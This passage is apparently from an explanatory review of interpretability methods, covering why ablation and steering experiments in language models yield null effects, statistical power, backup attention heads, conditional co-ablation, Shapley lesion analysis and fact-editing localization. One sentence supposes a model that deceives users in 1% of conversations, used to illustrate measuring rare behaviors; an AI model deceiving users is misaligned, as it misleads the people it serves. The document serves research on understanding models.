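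They also found low-ranked units whose directions closely matched a probe for the concept, and proposed adding these neighbors to the selection. With one ranking method, this raised the success rate for making output less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B, but only from 73.77% to 73.79% in Gemma-2-2B. Splitting is therefore worth checking for, but it won't explain every weak effect.

### Small changes that the model absorbs

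Even a well-chosen direction may have no effect if the steering strength is too low. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes gradually changing the activation after the first layer from one prompt's to another's. The output hardly changed within certain regions but changed sharply at their boundaries. Models with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries were sharper with more training and in larger models.

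Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured where these plateaus end. They rotated an early activation toward a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and recorded how far the activation near the end of the model moved. They counted the plateau as over when this movement passed a threshold. To set the threshold, they took the largest movement produced by each of the two directions being compared and halved the smaller one.

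An initial attempt used a single threshold for all directions, but on one measure the most responsive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. The insensitive directions never reached the threshold. A researcher who steers every feature with the same strength may likewise report null effects for features that only needed stronger steering.

The researchers also asked whether plateaus give special treatment to features. If sin α₁ and sin α₂ measure the rotation needed to break the plateau along two directions separately, and x and y are the parts of a mixed rotation along each, they model the boundary as

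(x / sin α₁)ᵖ + (y / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

Mixing two directions doesn't change the total dose needed when p = 2, but when p is higher, the mixture has to go further than either direction alone. The average p was 2.42 for differences between contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", 2.28 for SAE units, and 2.03 for random directions.

The difference is consistent, and the result for contrasting prompts held in six models, but it is small. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, p = 2.42 means the dose must be about 6% larger than at p = 2. Imperfect directions probably lead to underestimates of p, since p fell toward 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the features. Still, being slightly off target seems to matter much less here than the large differences in sensitivity. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see the result as evidence that models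 correct errors in a way that protects features, but they acknowledge that plateaus could have another cause, such as a general robustness learned in training.

Researchers need to test a range of strengths to check for a plateau. If the response stays flat and then rises before the text becomes incoherent, the null result at low strength gives no evidence about whether the model uses the concept. The usable range can be narrow. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always changed the logits but often made the text incoherent or off topic.

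### The wrong layer

The best layer to steer differs between models. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters toward or away from seven behaviors, trying every layer. The best layers were between 11 and 16 in two Llama models and a Mistral model, which all have 32 layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28, they were 17 to 19. Someone who copied a good layer from Llama to Qwen would steer too early, even after adjusting for the difference in depth.

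Raj's controls suggest that the effect of steering at the chosen layers depended on the direction. Across 109 settings, steering increased the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while random directions of the same length had an average effect near zero.

Whether any setting counts as usable also depends on how much damage the researcher will accept. Raj tried limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points on the drop in accuracy on each of three general tests, and required the lower end of the confidence interval to stay within the limit. Of the 56 combinations of model, behavior and steering direction (toward or away), 32 had no acceptable nonzero strength under the 1-point limit, compared with only one under the 3-point limit.

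Some of those 32 failures may be due to statistical noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 7% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. Accuracy is unchanged, but the confidence interval for the change extends more than a point below zero, so this harmless setting would fail the 1-point limit.

### How often behaviors resist steering

Large comparisons show how many failures come from the settings. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three steering methods on up to 36 models. One method uses function vectors, which combine the outputs of attention heads while a model reads examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding the vector should make the model perform the task without examples. The researchers counted how often this recovered at least a given share of the accuracy that the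 model reached with five examples:

| Share of accuracy recovered | Default settings | Best settings found |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% of cases | 76% of cases |
| At least 90% | 20% of cases | 52% of cases |

Each case is one model on one task. With default settings, 53% of cases fell short of the lower target even though the researchers tried every layer. Changing the strength and the number of heads reduced that share by 29 percentage points, so the settings caused more than half of the apparent failures. The true fraction may be smaller, because the researchers reported the best of many combinations on a test with only 50 word pairs, and some of those combinations will have scored well by luck.

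The other 24% of cases are harder to interpret. Da Silva and colleagues argue that the method assumes a few heads carry the task, which isn't always true. In one Mistral model, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total.

Bas and Novak studied 50 behaviors and compared steering with prompting. Steering Llama 3.1 8B toward personality traits scored 90.8 out of 100, slightly better than asking for the trait in the prompt (87.9). For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. The prompting score shows that the model has the knowledge to imitate these people, so the weak steering result reflects a limit of the intervention. Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15, which is within the range that Raj found best for a similar model, but that range might not suit public figures.

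Researchers disagree about whether such failures are predictable. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that steering was more reliable when examples with and without the behavior were well separated along the steering direction, and when the differences between matched examples pointed the same way. Bas and Novak, however, found no relationship between separation and success (a correlation of −0.045).

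The two studies may have measured different things. Bas and Novak used the difference between the groups' averages, while Braun's measures of separation also reflect how much each group varies. Two groups whose averages are 8 apart can overlap heavily if each has a standard deviation of 8, while groups only 4 apart with a standard deviation of 1 hardly overlap. The studies also tested different behaviors, so the difference in measures may not be the whole explanation.

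An average can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which steering moved 30–50% of inputs the wrong way. If steering raises the probability of a behavior by 10 points on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 10 points on the other 40%, the average change is only 2 points. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that a fixed steering strength can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. Plotting the change for each prompt would reveal both problems.

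### Estimates that miss an effect

Testing every component of a large model separately takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes in response to a tiny change in a component. In attribution patching, researchers multiply each component's gradient by the size of the intended intervention, which lets them estimate the effects of all components from a few runs.

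The gradient estimate fails when the response is flat near the starting point and steep further away. Suppose a head's attention to a word is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), with x = 6 in the intact model. The attention is 99.8% and the gradient is about 0.0025. If an ablation lowers x by 8, the estimated fall is 0.0025 × 8, or 2 percentage points. Attention actually falls to 11.9% at x = −2, a drop of 88 points.

Researchers at Google DeepMind addressed this problem in 2024 with a corrected method called AtP*, which recalculates the attention instead of extrapolating from the gradient. It also handles cancellation, in which a component's positive and negative effects along different paths nearly cancel, so a small error in either can make a real effect look like zero. Anyone who uses gradient estimates can check them by running true ablations on a random sample of the components that the estimate ranked low.

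### No room for a change

An improvement can't show up in a score that is already as high as it can go. Tucker and colleagues met this problem with two versions of BERT trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't imply "The actor danced". One version had been trained on many examples of this type and was right 99% of the time. The other always predicted that the second sentence followed, so it was right 50% of the time.

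Tucker and colleagues changed the activations to favor the correct grammatical structure, and neither model's accuracy changed significantly. One model was already 99% accurate, so it had almost no room to improve. Favoring an incorrect structure would have been a better test, because accuracy had plenty of room to fall. The other model could have improved by 50 points, so its null effect is more informative. In a separate test on ambiguous sentences, switching between structures never changed either model's probabilities by more than 1%, which supports the researchers' view that these models may not use grammar in this task.

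Rare behaviors cause the opposite problem. If a model deceives users in 1% of conversations, removing the feature responsible can lower the rate by at most one percentage point. Choosing prompts on which the behavior occurs about half the time leaves room for a change in either direction. Recording logits instead of answers also helps.

The test format also matters, so a null in one format is weak evidence about another. Raj's directions for refusal and hallucination worked on multiple-choice questions but not consistently in free text. An AI judge scored answers for refusal from 0 to 4, and the average was 2.62 without steering. Steering against refusal lowered it to 2.25, but steering toward refusal also lowered it, to 2.51. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score slightly, from 1.86 to about 2.08. With only 24 prompts per behavior in each model, small differences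 like these could be noise.

### Too few prompts

Suppose a model shows a behavior on 10% of prompts. A researcher runs 200 prompts normally and another 200 with the feature ablated, and counts 20 cases of the behavior each time. The observed difference is zero. Its standard error is

√(0.1 × 0.9/200 + 0.1 × 0.9/200) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, about ±6 points. A fall from 10% to 5% is well inside it. The researcher may have found no difference, but the data can't exclude the possibility that ablation halves the behavior.

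Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect of a given size. With 200 prompts per arm, the power to detect a halving is about 48%, so the experiment would miss it slightly more than half the time. Reaching 80% power, a common target, takes about 435 prompts per arm.

Using the same prompts in both arms can make the estimate much more precise. Suppose that ablation stops the behavior on 6 of 200 prompts and starts it on 6 others. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.06/200), or 1.7 points, and the interval narrows to about ±3.4 points, which excludes a halving. Taking several samples per prompt also reduces noise. Anthropic took ten samples per question and still warned that it might miss subtle effects.

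### Equivalence tests

Researchers can use equivalence testing to show that an effect is small. Before the experiment, they choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least that large, rather than zero as in an ordinary significance test, and the researchers need enough evidence to reject it.

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests: one checks whether the data rule out a decrease as large as the margin, and the other checks whether they rule out an increase that large. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can say that the effect is smaller than the margin. In practice, the researcher checks that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

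With a 10% behavior rate and a margin of 5 points, the number of separate prompts in each arm makes a large difference:

| Prompts per arm | 95% interval if both rates are 10% | Chance of detecting a true halving | Chance of showing equivalence if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±5.9 points | 48% | about 5% |
| 400 | ±4.2 points | 77% | 52% |
| 800 | ±2.9 points | 97% | 91% |

With 200 prompts, an equivalence test would almost never succeed, even for a feature that has no effect, because the two arms would have to produce nearly identical counts.

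The margin needs a justification. For a behavior that occurs on 10% of prompts, a margin of 10 percentage points would let a researcher call the feature's effect negligible even if ablation nearly eliminated the behavior. Choosing the margin after seeing the data has the same weakness, because the researcher can make it wide enough for almost any null result to pass.

### Positive controls

An equivalence test can show that an intervention had little effect, but not that the intervention was a good one. With enough prompts, ablating the wrong direction will easily pass the test, so researchers also need a positive control.

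A good control resembles the main experiment as closely as possible. For a feature at layer 12, this could mean ablating another layer 12 feature that is known to influence a similar behavior, using the same prompts and measure. The size of the control's effect matters too. Switching a model from English to Chinese is easy to detect, so detecting that switch doesn't show that the experiment could detect a 5-point change in refusals. Researchers can weaken the control until its effect is about the size of the smallest one they care about, then measure how often they detect it.

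Another control is to test the location by replacing the entire activation at the chosen layer and token with the one from a matched prompt that lacks the concept. If the behavior changes, that activation carries something the behavior depends on, and a null from ablating one direction there suggests that the direction doesn't capture it. If the behavior doesn't change, the model may already have moved the information to other tokens, or the measure may be insensitive. A null from ablating any single direction at that position would then be uninformative.

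Tucker and colleagues' experiments include a partial positive control. The same dropout probes that had no effect on the two sentence-judging models did change the outputs of the original BERT and the question-answering version. Because the method works in models with the same architecture, a general failure of the technique is less likely. The control doesn't show that the technique could have changed a judgment about whether one sentence follows from another. Testing that would require a sentence-judging model already known to rely on grammar.

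## Tests that separate an irrelevant feature from a redundant one

If a well-controlled ablation has no effect, researchers have to change something else in the model as well to find out whether the feature is causally irrelevant or redundant.

### A backup that looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each component separately in the intact model cannot always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. Their proof is an example. A main component supplies a signal q, which is 1 normally and 0 once an experimenter removes the component. Two other components, b and n, each have an activation of 1, and ablation sets it to 0. The output is

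Y = q + (1 − q) × b

When q is 1, the second term is zero, so b has no effect. When q is 0, Y equals b. The output never depends on n.

| Measurement | b | n |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Change in Y per small change in the component | 0 | 0 |
| Damage from removing it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Damage from removing it after the main component | 1 | 0 |

Any score based on the first three measurements must be the same for b and n. More prompts wouldn't help, because each measurement is exactly equal for b and n.

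The proof concerns a perfectly dormant backup, but many real backups have some effect in the intact model. It also doesn't cover measurements that compare components with each other, some of which are useful.

### Joint ablation

Let δ(A) be the damage from removing A, and δ(AB) the damage from removing A and B together. The interaction between A and B is

I(A,B) = δ(AB) − δ(A) − δ(B)

If removing A alone has no effect, δ(A) is zero and the interaction equals δ(AB) − δ(B), the extra damage from removing A once B is gone. An irrelevant feature never adds damage, so its interaction with every B is zero. A reliably nonzero interaction with even one B shows that A is relevant.

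The name movers in GPT-2 small and their backups provide a worked case. Gong and colleagues removed each group, then both, and measured the fall in the model's margin for the correct name, which is normally 2.57:

| Heads removed | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.30 |
| Both groups | 1.30 |

I = 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72

More than half of the joint damage appeared only when both groups were removed. Equally sized random sets of heads had roughly additive effects, so their interaction was close to zero.

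A positive interaction is evidence of redundancy in the broad sense. A negative interaction means that removing one component reduces the effect of removing the other. In Y = A and B, for example, removing either component stops Y and removing both has no further effect, so I = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

Testing pairs can still miss redundancy. If A, B and C are copies and any one of them is enough, every pair has zero interaction, because the damage appears only when all three are removed. This is a practical problem, since Dong found that three heads had to be removed to destroy copying in large Pythia models late in training.

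### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues propose a test that removes a whole set of components first. It has four steps:

1. Choose a set S of components already known to produce the behavior.
2. Remove each other component from the intact model and measure the effect on the output.
3. Remove S, then remove each of the other components again and measure its additional effect.
4. Rank the components by how much their effect grew.

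In symbols, the score of a component u is

score(u) = E(effect of u without S) − E(effect of u with S)

E measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gives it. If the model gives "Mary" 80% and "John" 20%, and an ablation lowers only the logit for "Mary" by 1, E is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Raising every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities, and E is zero in that case.

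Gong and colleagues also prove that removing S changes u's effect by the sum of all the interactions between u and members of S, including those that involve three or more components. In the example with three copies, let S contain B and C. Pairwise tests miss A's redundancy because both of its pairwise interactions are zero. But the interaction among all three is 1, so a single conditional test, removing A after B and C are gone, shows 1 unit of damage.

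Including too many features in S can hide redundancy, just as including too few can. Suppose Y = (A or B) and C, and all three features are on. Removing B makes A essential to Y. But removing both B and C already stops Y, so removing A as well makes no difference.

To test the method, Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as S and ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gives 1.

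| Basis for the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best standard attribution score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The third ranking does worse than conditional co-ablation because it includes heads that matter whether or not the name movers are present. Subtracting each head's normal effect removes the advantage those heads have in the ranking.

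The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, but its top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups, and its top 20 included about six. Some of the others may be real backups, though. When Gong and colleagues made a separate list without removing the name movers, two of its five heads were missing from the original list, and their tests suggested that the new group helps with recovery.

### Checks on the method

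The ranking might reflect only how heads respond to damage in general. To check this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and effect on the output. With these sets as S, the average AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Recovering the backups therefore depends on which heads are missing.

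All the known backups are in the last three layers, so a method that simply favored late heads could also score well. When the researchers ranked only the heads in those layers, the AUC was still 0.909. They also held layer normalization at its normal scale to prevent the rescaling that accounts for some self-repair, and the AUC rose to 0.983.

Another experiment suggests that the backups switch on gradually. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of 25% until they were completely silenced, and measured the average further damage from removing a backup at each step. It rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The earlier dose experiment swapped the name movers' outputs between sentences, so the response is gradual under complete silencing too. However, an average could hide sudden changes in individual heads or prompts.

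Some measurements of the intact model do identify the backup heads. Ranking heads by how closely their output size tracks that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the correct name gave 0.96. These results are consistent with the proof, which doesn't cover correlations between heads or attention patterns.

But a head can be active alongside a name mover without being able to replace it. Gong and colleagues therefore removed the name movers together with each method's top eight heads and compared the results with those from removing the known backups. The margins differed by an average of 1.79 for the correlation method, 1.24 for random heads and 0.99 for conditional co-ablation. Conditional co-ablation did better than random selection on this measure, but not by much.

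### When the main components are unknown

The method needs a known set S, which someone with an unexplained null effect may not have. A partial set can be enough, since the AUC was still 0.94 with only one of the three name movers in S. Adding unrelated heads to the full set lowered the AUC more, to 0.92 with one and 0.74 with four.

A researcher can also use A, the feature with the null effect, as S. Removing A first increases the damage from removing B by δ(AB) − δ(A) − δ(B), which is I(A,B). One pass through the model therefore tests A against every possible single partner, whether that partner is a dormant backup or an already active copy. The test would still miss a feature with two spare copies. Removing any pair would have no effect, so the results wouldn't show which component to add to S.

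The evidence beyond the name-mover task is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed heads of four functional types and tested whether the scores predicted which heads then helped the model recover. The average rank correlation was 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.20.

They also tested eight other models by removing the four main copying heads and then ten more. In every model, removing the ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random heads, but removing heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact model did about as much damage on average. These models had no list of known backup heads, and some of the remaining copying heads may have been active from the start, in which case an ordinary score could find them.

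### The completeness test

Researchers who have identified a circuit for a behavior may want to know whether they have left anything out. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs nearly as well as the whole model when everything outside it is ablated. But if a model contains two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, and needs only one for the behavior, C₁ passes this test by itself, and a researcher might conclude that C₂ is irrelevant.

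Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. Let F be performance, M the whole model and C the proposed circuit. For every subset K of C, the gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If the proposed circuit is C₁ and K is all of C₁, nothing remains of the circuit, but the model can still use C₂. The large gap reveals that something is missing.

The 26 heads in the name-mover circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Removing random subsets, or all the heads of one type, produced only small gaps. A greedy search, which built a subset one head at a time to maximize the gap, found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal margin on their prompts. The circuit was therefore incomplete, although the simpler tests had suggested otherwise.

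They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the name movers. Its performance was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's differed by 0.46. The smaller circuit would have looked better on faithfulness alone, but tests with random subsets of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete.

A related test, minimality, can reveal the effect of a component that seems to do nothing. A component passes if removing it changes performance after some other set of components has been removed. Every head in the circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the normal margin. But everything outside the circuit was already ablated, so some of these heads might make no difference when the rest of the model is running.

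### Averaging over many lesions

Neuroscientists had already developed a way to combine the results of many joint lesions. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues questioned whether single lesions were adequate even for simple neural systems in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003). *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004) then introduced an analysis based on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings among its members.

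A component's Shapley value is the average change in performance from restoring it, when all components are first removed and then restored one at a time. The average is taken over all possible orders of restoration.

| Circuit | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A or B | 1/2 | 1/2 | none in circuit |
| Y = A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | none in circuit |
| Y = (A and B) or C | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
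| Y = B, and nothing reads A | 0 | 1 | none in circuit |

In the third circuit, the earlier refusal example, restoring A turns on the refusal only if B has already been restored and C has not. This happens in one of the six possible orders, so A's value is 1/6, even though removing A and adding it both gave a null effect.

A value of zero doesn't prove irrelevance, because a component's helpful and harmful effects can cancel in the average. The values also don't distinguish redundancy from cooperation, since A and B each get 1/2 in both of the first two circuits. Telling these apart requires an interaction term. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) defines one using performance instead of damage, which reverses the sign and makes redundancy negative.

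When many components share a job, each one's value can be very small. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* uses the example of an orchestra, where the other string players can usually cover for one who is missing. Each player's value is small, but the section's total may be large. If 50 copies share a behavior equally, each one's value is only 2% of the total, which an experiment could easily miss.

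*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) applied Shapley analysis to a network of 19 neurons that played Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 had little effect on the score, but the Shapley analysis ranked it as the most important neuron.

Neuron 0 represented the choice to do nothing. One input excited it, and it inhibited itself through a connection back to itself. Removing only the inhibitory connection made the neuron overactive, so the network chose to do nothing too often and its score fell sharply. Removing the whole neuron did little harm, probably because it removed the excitatory input as well as the inhibition.

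Removing the input connection alone also had no particular effect. But once the inhibitory connection was gone, removing the input connection restored the score. If d is the damage from removing the inhibitory connection, the interaction is roughly 0 − d − 0 = −d. So the input connection was relevant despite its null effect, but it wasn't redundant, because nothing else performed the same function. A search that looked only for extra damage would have missed it.

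A feature in a language model could have a large Shapley value because of interactions that never occur in normal use. The calculation gives equal weight to states with one component restored, two restored, and so on, so much of a value can come from states in which most of the network is missing. A transformer in such a state may behave very differently from the intact model.

### The cost of testing every group

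Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. Gong and colleagues removed them one at a time, using 48 prompts, which took 180 seconds in total on a single GPU. At that speed, testing every pair would take about 26 hours, and testing every group of three would take about a year. Conditional co-ablation took six minutes because it tested each head only twice.

The task is easier for researchers investigating a single feature. Testing one head in Llama-3.1-8B with every possible partner requires 1,023 pairs instead of all 523,776. About half a million groups of three include this head, and testing them all would take roughly a day.

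Researchers usually estimate Shapley values by sampling some of the possible orders. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* reports that 1,000 orders gave essentially the same results as 10,000 in a simulated brain network. But the sample can miss a rare combination, and a redundant feature may matter only in such a combination.

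Another way to save work is to predict the results of the missing experiments. Kaufman and colleagues reanalyzed experiments on eight pairs of sensory neurons in a worm. There are 256 possible combinations of lesions to these pairs, and earlier researchers had tested 31. A statistical model trained on those results predicted the rest and explained 65–80% of the variation in experiments left out of its training. Such a model can extend patterns in the data but may not predict a backup that appears only in an untested combination.

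### Do large ablations break everything?

Any behavior will fail if researchers remove enough of the model, so damage from removing A and B together might be weak evidence about either. Researchers can compare that damage with the effect of removing random components of similar size, or of removing B and a random substitute for A. They can also check whether unrelated abilities remain intact.

Gong and colleagues' results show why these controls matter. When they removed the name movers and their known backups, the model still chose the correct name 71% of the time. This fell to 18% when they instead removed the name movers and eight heads chosen by the best score computed on the intact model. But the second ablation also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much as the first did, so it was worse evidence about the backups.

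*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) uses matched controls to study how models distinguish people from inanimate causes. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one such as "storm". The researchers looked for the connections responsible for this distinction in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

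They measured how much of the difference between such sentences a circuit could reproduce, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Disrupting the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced this score to between 0.01 and 0.06. They then disrupted other sets of 20, including the next 20 in the ranking and 100 random sets drawn from the top 200. Even the most damaging of these sets in each model left a score between 0.58 and 0.74. Disrupting 20 connections therefore doesn't generally destroy the behavior, and the first 20 are unusually important.

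### A search that found no backup

Punzo and colleagues also looked for a backup circuit. They removed the circuit they had found from each model's graph of connections and ran the same search on what remained. The best replacement scored at most 0.0004. When they removed only the top 20 connections, the best replacement scored between 0.02 and 0.06.

The researchers conclude that the models have no strong, compact backup that this method can find. They acknowledge that redundancy could be spread over many more connections, or that a backup might appear only with different data or a different measure of success.

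The main evidence against a complete backup is that disrupting 20 connections almost eliminated the behavior while the rest of the model was still running. If another complete route could produce the behavior, the model should have kept more of its ability. But parts of the route could still be redundant. One of the highest-scoring connections carries information from the input to the first MLP. Without it, two interchangeable later components might both lack the information they need. Similarly, in Y = (A or B) and C, removing C hides the fact that A and B are redundant.

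A positive control would make the failed search more informative. GPT-2 small was one of the four models, and its name-mover circuit has known backups, so the researchers could test whether the same search finds them. If it doesn't, the failure to find backups for animacy would be much weaker evidence that none exist.

### How far a null effect should change the odds

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher thinks a feature is equally likely to be irrelevant or relevant. An irrelevant feature gives a null effect 95% of the time, with false alarms in the other 5%. A relevant feature gives a null effect 60% of the time because other components often compensate. After a null effect, the probability that the feature is irrelevant is

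0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%

The result has barely changed the odds, because a null effect is common in both cases. Now suppose the researcher adds joint ablations, which reduce the chance that a relevant feature gives only null effects from 60% to 10%. If every test gives a null effect, the probability becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 90%

The conclusion also depends on what the researcher believed beforehand:

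| Probability of irrelevance before testing | After a null from single ablation | After nulls from joint ablation too |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 51% |
| 50% | 61% | 90% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% |

The first row might describe a feature that has already changed the behavior in a well-controlled steering experiment. The last row might describe a randomly chosen SAE unit, because most units probably have little to do with any particular behavior.

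The calculation is based on a 5% false-alarm rate for the whole set of tests. If the researcher tries 20 partners and each test has a 5% rate, an irrelevant feature will produce at least one false alarm about 64% of the time. Limiting each test to 0.25% would bring the overall rate back to about 5%, but the researcher would need more prompts to keep the same chance of detecting a real backup.

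## What it means to locate a behavior in a model

When researchers say that a behavior is located somewhere in a model, they can mean four different things. Take a model that completes "27 + 15 =" with "42", and some point inside it:

- Information: a probe can read the answer at this point.
- Route: the computation passes through this point.
- Control: an experimenter can change the answer from this point.
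- Execution: this part does the adding.

One claim can be true without the others. By the last layer, the model may have finished adding, but a probe can still read 42 there and an experimenter can still steer the answer to 43. A neuron that helps carry the ten does part of the adding, but increasing its activation while the model processes a sentence about the weather may have no effect.

A null effect counts against some of these claims more than others:

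| Claim | Null on removal | Null on steering |
|---|---|---|
| Information | No evidence against it | No evidence against it |
| Route | Evidence that this is not the only route | Weak evidence, because other routes may decide the outcome |
| Control | Evidence against control by removal | Evidence against control at that strength on those prompts |
| Execution | Evidence that no other part depends on this one to do the job | Weak evidence, because the part may lack its usual inputs |

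Neither null result shows whether the information is present. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and decoding the word from the ripples. The ripples carry the information, but the pond does nothing with it. On the account they describe, an activation pattern represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences behavior in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent it.

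Positive effects do not settle the location either, because control is much easier to show than execution.

### Editing facts in the wrong place

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared where a model seems to store a fact with where researchers can change it. They found the apparent location by causal tracing:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of". It gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
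2. Add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Keep the noise, restore the normal MLP activations at one token in a few neighboring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

They then edited the model with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. For 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly, tracing did not predict where editing would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

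ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact. In this wider comparison, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Tracing shows where activations carry enough information to recover a fact. Hase and colleagues conclude that this is a separate question from where an experimenter can control the model's answer by editing. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so.

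### Steering truthfulness from random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones, and steering those heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch steered 16 random sets of 16 heads in the same way. The random sets did much worse than the chosen heads, and many had no noticeable effect. An effect at the chosen heads and a null elsewhere looks like good evidence that the behavior is located in the chosen heads.

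They then trained an edit for each set of heads instead of calculating a steering direction from average activations. At the chosen heads, the trained edit worked about as well as training without restricting the heads. But it often worked just as well at the same random heads that had seemed to have no effect, so the earlier null results had come from a poor intervention. When they tested 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the unrestricted training, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

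The trained edits were not completely local, though. Wang and Veitch limited which heads an edit could add to, but the edit's strength could depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore use information about truth from other heads. Training also gave the model a new connection, so a successful edit shows that the head can be used to control the behavior, but not what the head normally does. Heads chosen by probes still did slightly better than random heads on multiple-choice questions.

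Wang and Veitch conclude that successful editing alone provides little or no evidence of where a behavior is located. In their view, it isn't useful to say a behavior is located somewhere if editing there works no better than editing a random alternative.

### The dormant pathway

An intervention can also succeed by using a pathway that the model normally leaves idle. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate this with a network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

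h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals the input, and h₃ does the work. The unit h₁ tracks the input but has no connection to the output. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose an experimenter runs the network with x = 1 and copies in values from a run with x = 5:

| What the experimenter copies | Hidden units afterward | Output |
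|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Copying h₁, h₂ or both has no effect, but copying only the direction between them has as much effect as copying h₃. The two runs differ along that direction only because h₁ differs. Copying the direction puts half of that difference into h₂, which changes the output.

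Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model has to choose between "Mary" and "John". They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP so that copying the activation along it from a prompt with the names in the opposite order would favor the wrong name. Copying it lowered the margin for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, copying lowered the margin by only 13.5%, and copying all of the MLP's activations raised it by 8%. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction can exist whatever the MLP has learned.

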